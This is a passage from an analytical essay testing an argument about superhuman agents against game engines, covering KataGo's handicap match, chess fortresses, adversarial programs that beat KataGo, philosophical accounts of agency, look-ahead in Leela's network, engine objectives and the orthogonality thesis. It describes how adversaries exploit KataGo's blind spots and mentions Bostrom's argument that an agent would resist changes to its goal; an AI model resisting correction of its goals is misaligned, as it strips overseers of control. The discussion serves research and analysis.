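The settings are harder to judge. The objection that ordinary chess engines don't play well from behind applies less to KataGo, which has a mode for handicap games. Its developers trained it on games in which one copy of KataGo had many more simulations per move than the other. The copy with more simulations learned to try aggressive moves that an opponent who was worse at reading ahead would struggle to answer. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, where KataGo's creator David Wu was working, names the engine's play in handicap games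 as a reason for its early popularity.

KataGo's odd opening in the first game made Morse suspect that its handicap mode was on, but he believes the organisers had turned down some of its features for the match, making it less aggressive than it should have been. The sponsors hope to hold the match every year. They have talked about keeping the two-stone handicap next time, but turning on the handicap mode and letting KataGo compute during its opponent's turns. If Shin then loses badly, the gap between them is larger than two stones.

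Morse thinks that in all three games Shin was better than KataGo at reading, the Go term for working out sequences of moves in one's head. Shin could follow two lines to the end and find that both left him ahead by seven, eight or nine points, but he could not reliably tell which was better, whereas KataGo could. If Morse is right, KataGo's advantage lies mainly in judging positions, which is hard to explain by the speed that Vinge called weakly superhuman. One teacher's assessment of three games cannot establish this, and KataGo's judgement during play comes partly from its search. But his view is consistent with AlphaZero's win over Stockfish, which searched a thousand times as many positions.

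### Draws that Stockfish takes for wins

In some positions a beginner can evaluate the board better than the strongest engine. The essay on Stockfish gives an example in which White has extra rooks but no way to break through a blocked position, a defence chess players call a fortress. Black never has to capture the rooks White offers and can simply move the king back and forth. The game is an obvious draw, but Stockfish scores it as clearly winning for White.

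Stockfish misjudges a fortress because it can search only so far before it has to evaluate the position. White still has extra rooks in every position it reaches, so it scores every line as good for White. The score becomes accurate only when the search reaches the draw under the fifty-move rule, which can be fifty moves by each side away. A person can see that nothing will ever change without looking ahead. According to the essay, Leela Chess Zero does no better on these positions.

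Fortresses also occur outside specially built examples. The essay's author and a friend once spent a long time on a puzzle that they believed was a draw, because the enemy king sat in a fortress ten moves into the main line. The answer key gave a different result, but when they stepped through the engine's recommended moves one at a time, the engine's evaluation also fell to a draw.

A commenter on the essay explains why such an obvious fault has lasted. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of test games against the old version. Programmers know several ways to detect fortresses, but fortresses are rare, and the extra code has not won enough games to justify adding it. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a version that handles fortresses but is slightly weaker overall. So the developers could probably fix this fault, but they leave it because they are selecting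 for wins. The essay's author suspects a deeper problem. Some composed chess puzzles have solutions a couple of hundred moves long. People can find these solutions because each move is forced, but the number of branches overwhelms an engine.

Neither kind of position helps people much in an actual game. Someone who recognises fortresses better than Stockfish still has to reach one before Stockfish wins, and even then the result is usually a draw.

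### Beating KataGo with bad Go

The weaknesses researchers found in KataGo are more serious because people can use them to win. In 2022 a team began training programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo. An adversary plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns whatever works, including moves that would fail against any other opponent.

*Champion Model Is No Go* describes the first successful adversary, which got KataGo to end the game too early. The adversary claimed a small area and scattered a few weak stones elsewhere. KataGo treated those stones as already dead and passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules the researchers used, the stray stones kept the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory, so KataGo lost. A human player would call this a dispute about scoring, because under the rules people normally use, the two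 players would agree to remove the dead stones and KataGo would win easily.

That complaint does not apply to a later adversary, which captures KataGo's stones. The adversary lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo continues to evaluate the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the ring can no longer be saved, and the adversary captures all of it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that this attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any professional. People could also learn the attack. One of the paper's authors, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on an online Go server, without computer help during play.

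The same group then tested whether KataGo could be made safe. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, published in July 2024, gives the results of three attempts:

- KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attacks to its self-play training. A newly trained adversary beat the updated KataGo 91 per cent of the time.
- The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final adversary still won 81 per cent of its games.
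- They suspected that KataGo's type of network attends too much to local detail, so they trained a Go engine from scratch with a different type, a vision transformer. An adversary beat that one 78 per cent of the time.

The adversaries remained poor Go players, and Adam Gleave, who led the research, said his team had beaten them "fairly easily". KataGo has since added support for transformers, which its developers consider stronger for the same amount of computation, and volunteers still collect positions it misreads for it to train on. Neither step is certain to fix the weakness, because the adversaries also beat one engine that was a transformer and another that had trained on positions from earlier attacks.

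These results do not fit the Elo system. A score of 97 per cent against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it. KataGo is far above any amateur, but amateurs beat the adversary, so the adversary would have to be rated both above KataGo and below the amateurs. A rating is a fair summary of strength only when players who beat strong opponents also tend to beat weak ones. That is usually true of people and ordinary engines, but not of a player trained against a single opponent.

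Shin won by playing sound Go with a head start, so his match shows how much better KataGo plays than the best human. The adversarial attacks instead show that someone who plays badly can still win if they know where KataGo goes wrong.

### What "better" has to mean

Wu told Scientific American that strong Go engines are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases", and Gleave's team has started to call them "typically superhuman". Premise 1, that engines are better than any human at their game, could mean that they beat everyone in ordinary play or that there is no position in which a person can outdo them. It is true by a wide margin in the first sense but false in the second, because a beginner can recognise some chess draws that Stockfish misses and an amateur using the right trick has repeatedly beaten KataGo at Go.

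We do not usually hold people to the second standard. A club player may know an opening trap that catches a grandmaster, and the grandmaster is still the better player. But this comparison understates the sceptic's case, because the grandmaster would fall for the trap once or twice and then learn to avoid it. KataGo's network does not change between games, and it lost to the same trick 14 times out of 15. A human player of similar strength would have worked out what was happening long before the end. When we call a person good at Go, we partly mean that they learn from losing, which KataGo can do only when its developers retrain it.

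An engine can therefore be far stronger than every human in ordinary play and still lack an ability that every serious human player has. Premise 1 still holds if it means only that engines beat the best people in normal play, even when those people get a substantial head start. But the best real examples of superhuman play have weaknesses that we can find, so they don't fit a picture of a smarter agent that has none. Finding the worst of these weaknesses took a program that played huge numbers of games against KataGo.

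## Whether a game engine counts as an agent

According to Premise 2, an engine is an agent with a fixed goal. Some philosophers would call a system an agent if treating it as pursuing a goal is the best way to predict its behaviour. Others also require that it has learned its behaviour, or that it can reflect on its reasons. Three cases help to compare these views: an engine with its search, a thermostat, and an endgame table connected to a program that plays the move the table lists as best.

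### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose an engine playing White can either take Black's queen without losing a piece in return or move a rook to the far end of the board and give checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways for an opponent to predict what a chess computer will do.

From the physical stance, the opponent works out the machine's behaviour from its electrical state and the laws of physics. This would work in principle but take impossibly long, so people mostly use this stance to explain breakdowns, such as a machine that won't move because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the opponent uses knowledge of the program. Someone who knows that Stockfish scores checkmate above any gain of material, and that its search will find a mate in one, can predict the rook move. In most positions,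 though, they would have to carry out the engine's whole search themselves. From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the machine as wanting to win and knowing where the pieces are, then asks what the most rational move would be, which anyone who knows the rules can answer within seconds.

Dennett calls something an intentional system if people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This definition does not depend on whether a chess computer "really" has desires, because the predictions are the same if we speak of its goal specifications instead. Dennett did not think chess computers were good models of a mind, and he called the rationality of a machine that only plays chess "pinched and artificial".

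Taking the intentional stance toward an engine means predicting its moves by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and goals. These predictions fail where the engine's design is flawed. For example, we would expect KataGo to rescue a large ring of stones that an opponent is surrounding, and we can predict that it won't only if we know how its network misreads such rings. Dennett advises assuming at first that the machine is fully rational, then lowering that estimate wherever its play reveals flaws.

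Dennett's definition also includes very simple systems. We can predict what a thermostat will do by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but saying that it turns the heating on below 20 works just as well.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by the outputs it gives for each input, and an agent by the function it tries to maximise. An observer who starts with even odds between the two watches the system's outputs *y* in response to inputs *x*, and then applies Bayes' rule:

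$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}$$

*M_d* is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the device descriptions considered, and *M_g* is the same average over possible goals. One option is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit of length. For each goal, the calculation assumes that the system usually chooses the best action but sometimes makes a mistake.

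A thermostat's probability of being an agent is near one half, because describing it as an agent and describing it as a device are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network, even without tree search. Describing the network as a device requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. By the same reasoning, an endgame table is an agent, because the table is enormous but the description "plays perfectly" predicts every entry in it.

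The result depends on how the observer weights the descriptions. A short program could calculate perfect endgame play from the rules, and that program would also count as a short device description. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising devices for computing time. But then almost anything may look like an agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time needed to work out their best action, so they suggest a penalty on goals to compensate.

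### Would it act differently if the world changed?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would look like an agent that wants to stop the water. They propose instead that a system is an agent if it would change its policy (how it chooses actions) when its actions affected the world differently. A company meets this definition because it will change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. The rock does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

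A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not.

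Suppose a new rule of chess lets pawns capture straight ahead. AlphaZero's policy network would keep recommending squares directly in front of enemy pawns until it was retrained. The tree search, however, works from a list of the rules. Once a programmer has updated the list, the search finds that the pawn can capture on the next move and avoids those squares. Kenton and colleagues ask how a system behaves when it is aware of a change, and an engine gets that information from its list of rules. Updating the list therefore supplies the information their question requires, although a sceptic could call it redesigning the engine. An endgame table has no such list to update, so its entries would stay the same until someone recomputed them.

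### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. A system is goal-directed towards a utility function *U* to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising *U* predicts its decisions well. For a policy π that makes decisions *D* on the basis of information **Pa**_D, they define the score as

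$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here |dom(*D*)| is the number of available options. The set Π_U contains the most random policy for each achievable level of success at *U*. The score is therefore how much better the best of these policies predicts the system than a uniform guess does.

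In one example, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also assigns the cheese a probability of 80 per cent, and its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

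A thermostat that always switches correctly scores 0.69 per decision. A chess player with 35 legal moves could score up to 3.56 per move, or about 142 over 40 moves. Real engines score less, partly because several moves are often equally good. In an endgame with 20 legal moves, a lookup table that always plays a winning move scores 3.00 if only one move wins, but only 0.69 if ten do. Doing well at a task provides less evidence of a goal when many other actions would do equally well. The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a program that always found the one losing move would score as high as one that always found the one winning move.

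The endgame table gets the highest possible score at this task, although it only looks up answers during play. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that examining a system's internal workings could have advantages over judging it by its behaviour.

### Learning and acting for reasons

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) sets two conditions for being an agent, both about how a system's behaviour comes about. First, the system must produce at least some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, because of a process that includes learning. Second, that process must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote some specific feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

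AlphaZero satisfies both of Butlin's conditions because it learned from the results of complete games, in which each move affected the positions it faced later. It remains an agent after training ends because its moves still result from that learning, so Butlin disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen policies. The thermostat and the endgame table fail because they learned nothing. Deep Blue would probably fail too, because Butlin says planning with a model the programmers supplied is not enough.

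Butlin also denies that a system is an agent if it only learned to copy one from examples. On this view, two networks could choose the same move in every position even if only one of them was an agent. This may be a reasonable way to use the word, but premise 2 requires only a weaker sense of it. People who study an engine learn from its moves and its search, which would be the same however it was trained.

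*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2024) describes a system's agency along five dimensions instead of giving a single verdict: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Dung gives a chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness, which all living things also have. A higher level requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to them. An engine with a tree search does this, because it gets the consequences of moves from the rules and the value of those consequences from the value network. The policy network alone is closer to habit, since it rates moves directly. Dung also counts AlphaGo's simulations as evidence of some ability to plan.

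In a 2023 article that Dung quotes, Butlin argued that systems of this kind act for reasons because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions and act on those facts. Dung replies that this is only the higher level of goal-directedness. Human reasons usually involve beliefs that people can reflect on and then endorse or reject, which an engine cannot do. Dung leaves open whether there are other ways of acting for reasons.

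The table compares the accounts. The verdicts on the endgame table follow from applying each definition to it.

| Account | Engine with search | Thermostat | Endgame table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes | Barely | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | Yes | About even odds | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, if its search can use new rules | Only together with its designers | Only together with the program that computes it |
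| MacDermott and colleagues | High score | Highest score for a small task | Highest score |
| Butlin | AlphaZero yes, Deep Blue probably not | No | No |
| Dung | Pursues a goal and plans, but doesn't reflect | Minimal goal-directedness at most | Minimal goal-directedness at most |

AlphaZero with its search passes all of these tests except reflection. The endgame table passes only the tests based on behaviour alone, so it is a poor example of an agent even though it plays better than any engine.

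### Does the network itself look ahead?

AlphaZero's tree search plainly looks ahead. It is harder to tell whether a policy network also looks ahead when it picks a move in one pass, without a search. The network might only have learned which moves tend to look good.

Strong play without search does not settle the question. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on Stockfish's evaluations. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) credits this network with grandmaster-level strength. But Stockfish used search to produce those evaluations, so the network learned from the results of looking ahead. It might also have learned to look ahead internally.

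*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead. This network is at least as strong as Ruoss's, and without search it reached a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate set of internal values, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

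They tested this in three ways:

- They changed a detail of the position that mattered for the solution, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activations for one square back into the original run. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.
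- One component of the network often carries information from the square of that later move to the square of the first. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. That did more damage than removing the component's other 4,095 links together.
- They trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the square of the later move from the network's activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

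The first two results matter most, because a probe can find information that a network never uses. But the researchers chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so the results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested a chess network on 609 puzzles with two possible lines. Interfering with the network's processing of the squares involved in one line often made it choose the other. Cruz also found traces of later moves, up to the seventh, counting both sides' moves. That seems to be near the network's limit, and how much it looks ahead depends heavily on the type of position.

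The network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. It reports 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The network still showed signs of look-ahead, but it usually replaced a sacrifice or other forcing move with a quiet one.

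Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's last layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible. When they altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

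The full engine can correct most of these mistakes. When the researchers ran the search that Leela uses in training, it gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. The engine with its search is a better example of a system that pursues a goal than the network alone, which sometimes finds a way to win but plays a different move.

### No self, no memory and no stake

Many people will still feel that an engine lacks something an agent needs. It has no view of itself, remembers nothing from one game to the next, and nothing happens to it if it loses.

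One reply to this objection is that it takes humans as the standard. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to start from human intentional action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Bacteria avoid harmful substances without any model of themselves. An engine choosing a move needs to represent the board, the legal moves and the likely result, but not the computer it runs on. A self-model would matter for other goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

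Remembering past games affects how well a system pursues its goal. A person with amnesia who forgets every game as soon as it ends would fall for the same trap repeatedly, as KataGo did, but we would still think they were trying to win. Within a game, an engine has little need to remember earlier moves, because it can get nearly everything relevant about them from the position and the rules.

The hardest objection to dismiss is that an engine has no stake in the game. A person trying to win usually cares about the result, and nothing in an engine's design suggests that it does. If pursuing a goal requires caring about it, engines do not pursue goals. But Bostrom's hypothetical sand-counting machine need not care about sand either. It only has to choose actions for their effect on the count, as an engine chooses moves for their effect on the result.

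On Butlin's account, winning counts as success for AlphaZero itself because training preserved the weights that led to wins and changed those that led to losses, much as natural selection preserves hearts that pump blood well. A heart has a function but is not an agent, and AlphaZero differs because its training also taught it to choose moves for what they make possible later in the game.

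## What goal the engine pursues, and whether the same skill can serve another

Premise 2 also requires the engine's goal to be fixed. A person's ultimate goal can be hard to work out, but we can point to the part of AlphaZero's program that contains its goal.

### Where the goal sits

When a game ends, AlphaZero applies the rules and records a score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. This score is the only thing in the system that ranks one outcome above another. Training teaches the value network to predict the score, and the search picks moves that lead to positions with high predictions.

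The search rarely reaches a finished game until the last few moves, so for most of the game the engine maximises the value network's estimate of the result. That estimate can be wrong. KataGo loses large rings of stones because its network predicts that they are safe, not because its objective rewards losing them. An engine, like a person, can aim to win and still lose the game by mistake.

Programmers choose the score for each outcome, and even small changes can affect how an engine plays. AlphaGo Zero maximised its probability of winning, because Go with a half-point komi has no draws. Chess and shogi can end in draws, so Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero maximise the expected outcome instead. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a certain draw is worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing, because the gamble also averages 0. Someone who needed a win in the last round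 of a tournament would take the gamble, but AlphaZero would be indifferent unless a programmer lowered the score for a draw.

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate people, and self-play then adjusted it towards what Silver (2016) calls "the correct goal of winning games".

### Winning by half a point

In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning and ignores the margin. The match against Lee Sedol a year earlier had not revealed this, because all five games ended in resignation and so had no final score.

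Suppose AlphaGo has two possible moves near the end of a game. The safe move gives it a 95 per cent chance of winning by half a point, and the bold move gives it an 85 per cent chance of winning by twenty. For simplicity, assume that if a move fails, AlphaGo loses by the same margin. AlphaGo compares only the chances of winning, so it plays the safe move. A player who earned money for every point would compare the average margins, which are 0.45 points for the safe move (0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5) and 14 points for the bold move (0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 20), and play the bold one.

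AlphaGo also played endgame moves that gave up points without making its win any safer, which Go players call slack moves. *SAI*, by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, traces these moves to AlphaGo's win-or-lose reward, under which a move certain to win by half a point has the same value as one certain to win by twenty. Wu notes that when all moves have equal value, the search visits them roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. So AlphaGo played whichever winning move its policy network favoured, and training never corrected the habit because slack moves don't lose games.

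The chess version of AlphaZero also plays without regard to how quickly it wins. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained it on a variant in which players may capture their own pieces. It occasionally captured its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. A quick mate and a slow one both score +1, so delaying the win did not lower its score.

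The same scoring can produce odd play when the engine is behind. Losing by thirty points counts the same as losing by one, so an engine that rates its position as losing gains nothing by keeping the score close. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* describes how AlphaGo, once it estimated that it was behind in the fourth game against Lee, played strange moves that seemed to test him. The moves lost it points, Lee answered accurately, and AlphaGo resigned.

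But some of the points AlphaGo gave away were probably mistakes. In *Challenge Match*, Fan, Gu and Zhou discuss move 58 of the fifth game, which let a group of AlphaGo's own stones die. Fan Hui, the professional who wrote the commentary, calls the move foolish by human standards, yet AlphaGo's estimate of its chances barely changed. Ten moves later, it had used the changed position on the left to make a large gain at the bottom, and its estimate had passed 70 per cent. Fan still thinks it may have missed a chance to settle the game at move 58. If he is right, the move was an error by AlphaGo's own standard, and its estimate stayed steady because the value network failed to detect the error.

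We therefore learn little about the goal from a single lost point, and more from changing the goal and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

### Adding points to the goal

KataGo's objective includes a term for the score. Wu added it to make the engine more useful for handicap games and for people analysing their own play. If *x* is KataGo's final margin in points, the search maximises the expected value of

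$$u(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)+c_{score}\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *b* is the width of the board, *x*₀ is the margin the network expects when the search begins, and *c_score* sets how much the score matters. Wu set *c_score* to 0.4 for most of KataGo's main training run. The arctangent curve is steepest around *x*₀ and flattens further out, so the engine gets credit for a few likely extra points but little for pursuing a huge, improbable gain.

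The table applies three objectives to the earlier example and to a choice between two certain wins. It sets *x*₀ to 0, meaning that the network predicts a nearly level score when the search begins.

| What the engine maximises | 95% chance of winning by ½ | 85% chance of winning by 20 | Certain win by ½ | Certain win by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning (AlphaGo) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
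| Average margin in points | 0.45 | 14 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Winning plus a score term (KataGo) | 0.906 | 0.845 | 1.007 | 1.207 |

KataGo still chooses the safe move over the bold one, but it will accept some risk for a bigger win. It would switch to the bold move if that move's chance of winning rose to about 88 per cent, whereas AlphaGo would switch only above 95 per cent. If both moves were certain to win, KataGo would choose the twenty-point win, while AlphaGo would have no preference.

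Morandin and colleagues built a program, SAI, whose objective they can change after training. It plays on a small board of 9 by 9 lines and derives from Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. SAI's network estimates how likely the player to move would be to win with *x* bonus points:

$$\tau(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+x)}}$$

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board, and β increases with the network's confidence in that lead. Suppose that late in a game SAI leads by 5.5 points, counting komi, and β is 5. A move that loses four points lowers its probability of winning from almost 1 to 0.9994, a change that would hardly affect the search. But SAI's programmers can make the search evaluate positions as if the game were level. The same move then lowers the probability from 0.5 to almost zero, and SAI avoids it.

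In comparisons of their play, SAI made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero. The programs were also trained differently, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of their objectives. Still, it supports the view that slack moves come mostly from the objective rather than an inability to count points.

Writing about AlphaGo's match against Lee in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) noted that people expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory, because people do that when they are trying to win. But territory was not part of AlphaGo's goal, so it didn't build a lead unless doing so improved its chances of winning. He wrote this after the second game and later warned that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth had partly undermined the point, since close-looking games might be a quirk of its search. SAI and KataGo support the point better. An engine's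 games can show that a system with a fixed goal may discard things that people value and that usually go along with that goal.

### One method, different goals

KataGo's training illustrates one part of the orthogonality thesis, that the same goal can go with many levels of skill. Wu estimates that its network reached strong or top amateur level in less than a day, strong professional level in under two days, and superhuman level in about a week. The goal stayed the same throughout, apart from a small cut in the weight on score, from 0.5 to 0.4.

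People usually cite AlphaZero's three games to illustrate many goals at one level of skill. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the exploration noise, which they adjusted to the number of legal moves. In the 100-game matches reported in their 2017 preprint, AlphaZero won 28 and lost none against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the champion shogi program Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training. These results show that the method is general, but they are weaker evidence about goals, because chess and Go also differ in their boards and moves. To isolate the goal, we need engines that face the same positions with the same legal moves but pursue different results.

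Tomašev and colleagues worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to retrain AlphaZero from scratch for nine variants of chess. Eight change which moves are legal, for example by abolishing castling or letting pawns move sideways. The ninth changes what counts as winning. Stalemate, where a player is not in check but has no legal move, is a draw in ordinary chess, but in this variant the player who forces it wins.

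An engine trained on ordinary chess avoids stalemating an opponent it is beating, because that would turn a win (+1) into a draw (0). Under the new rule, which counts stalemate as a win, AlphaZero often chose stalemate even when it could have given checkmate. Stalemate ended 37.2 per cent of the games that had a winner.

We cannot say exactly how AlphaZero's skill at the variant compares with its skill at ordinary chess, because the variants had no strong players or programs to measure it against. The researchers relied on Kramnik's assessment of the games and assumed that small rule changes would leave AlphaZero's strength about the same. That assumption is reasonable, but they did not measure the equal skill that the thesis is about.

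### Reversing the aim

In losing chess, also known as antichess, players win by getting rid of all their pieces. They must capture whenever they can, and the king can be captured like any other piece. Programmers have adapted Stockfish into an engine called Fairy-Stockfish, which plays this game and many other variants. It looks ahead and assumes strong replies much as Stockfish does, but in losing chess it tries to give its pieces away.

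Losing chess also changes the rules about captures and the king. A purer reversal would keep all the rules of movement and swap +1 and −1 for checkmate, so that the checkmated player wins. Playing bad chess, such as leaving one's king exposed, would not work in this game, because the opponent is trying not to give checkmate. Chess problems called selfmates set this task for White alone, who has to force an unwilling Black to give checkmate and usually needs a lot of material to do it. A queen helps whether the goal is to give checkmate or to receive it, and so does the ability to see which replies a move leaves open.

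These cases fit the distinction that *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws between two parts of intelligence, predicting what will happen and steering towards an outcome. Two minds that are very good at prediction tend to agree because they can check their predictions against the same reality, but two that are very good at steering may pursue opposite outcomes, like skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. The page gives Stockfish as an example of steering because the engine brings chess games to checkmate whatever a human opponent tries.

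An engine for ordinary chess and one for losing chess are small, real examples of the orthogonality thesis. People who play both can see that the same kind of foresight serves either aim, which gives the thesis some content beyond being logically consistent.

### What has to be relearned

The search code will maximise whatever score it receives, but the trained networks are specific to the goal they were trained on. Suppose someone takes AlphaZero, fully trained on ordinary chess, and reverses the scores for checkmate, so that giving checkmate loses the game. When White is a queen ahead, the value network still returns something close to +1 for White, because it learned what happens when both players try to give checkmate. Reversing the sign of its output would not fix this, because the reversed value would indicate that White is nearly lost, even though White might be able to use the extra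 queen to force Black to give checkmate. The policy network would also keep suggesting moves that suit the old goal, so both networks would need new training.

The result of a game depends on what both players are trying to do, so a network that predicts results has the goal built into its predictions. Prediction and steering are therefore less separate in an engine than the distinction between them suggests. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* itself says that real AI systems do not have separate modules for the two.

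One network can serve several goals if its training covered them. KataGo's network receives the komi and several details of the rules as inputs, and it trained on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, so a user can change these settings without retraining it. In SAI, the same trained network can serve a search that maximises either the chance of winning or the number of points. But these two goals are closely related, because both depend mostly on estimating who is ahead and by how much.

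Most of an engine's skill is knowledge of how to reach one particular kind of result. This is evidence against picturing a smart agent as a general problem-solver that can be given any goal. It is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which does not claim that an agent could change goals without relearning anything.

The narrow range of goals is a more serious limit. Every goal in these examples is a win under some set of rules, or a win plus a preference about the score. A short program can check at the end of the game whether the engine has achieved it, and one player's gain is the other's loss. AlphaZero's method would also work with outcomes we wouldn't normally call a win. For example, a programmer could give +1 to whoever finishes with a king in the corner. But even modest changes to the goal can cause trouble. Morandin and colleagues think the final score alone would probably be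 a poor reward for training, because a single point can change the winner and make learning unstable. Although an engine can in principle be trained for any goal, some goals may be much harder in practice than others, and we can't tell how much harder from a handful of board games.

### A goal the engine cannot question

One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would think about its goal and give it up if it were pointless or wrong. On this view, intelligence and goals are not independent, because intelligence includes the ability to see which goals are worth having.

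AlphaZero's consistent pursuit of winning is no evidence against this objection, because the engine has no means of revising its goal. Its policy and value outputs estimate which moves to consider and how the game will end. Neither can change how the program scores a finished game, and nothing in the engine represents that score as something that could have been different. Making AlphaZero stronger at chess would not give it a way to evaluate whether winning is worthwhile.

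Bostrom gives a different reason to expect an intelligent agent to keep its goal. An agent that considered changing its goal would see that the change would make its present goal less likely to be achieved, so it would usually have reason to prevent the change. Game engines don't test this argument, because it concerns agents that can think about their goals and decide to keep them, and engines never face that decision.

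Premise 2 is therefore true of AlphaZero in a limited sense. AlphaZero chooses moves to serve one fixed goal, and it would do so at any level of skill. But it never reviews that goal, and neither would a smarter agent modeled on it. A human player is a better model for an agent that reviews its goal and still keeps it, since a grandmaster can doubt that chess is worth a lifetime's work and still play to win that evening.

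## Knowing who will win without knowing the moves

A weak chess player can be almost certain that Stockfish will beat them and have no idea how. Predicting the result is the easiest of the four degrees of understanding. Premise 3 requires more, because it says that people can understand what an engine's superiority consists in. Still, it is strange that the weaker player can predict the result far better than the moves, since both players see the whole board and know all the rules, and only the moves decide the result.

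### Kasparov and Mr. G

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what we expect to see if we believe that Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player. Suppose Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak spectator can only guess the next move by looking for the best one they can find, so they make the same guess whichever of the two is playing. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only their forecast of the result, because they put more probability on final positions that are wins for him. A draw or a loss would count against the belief, so it is testable.

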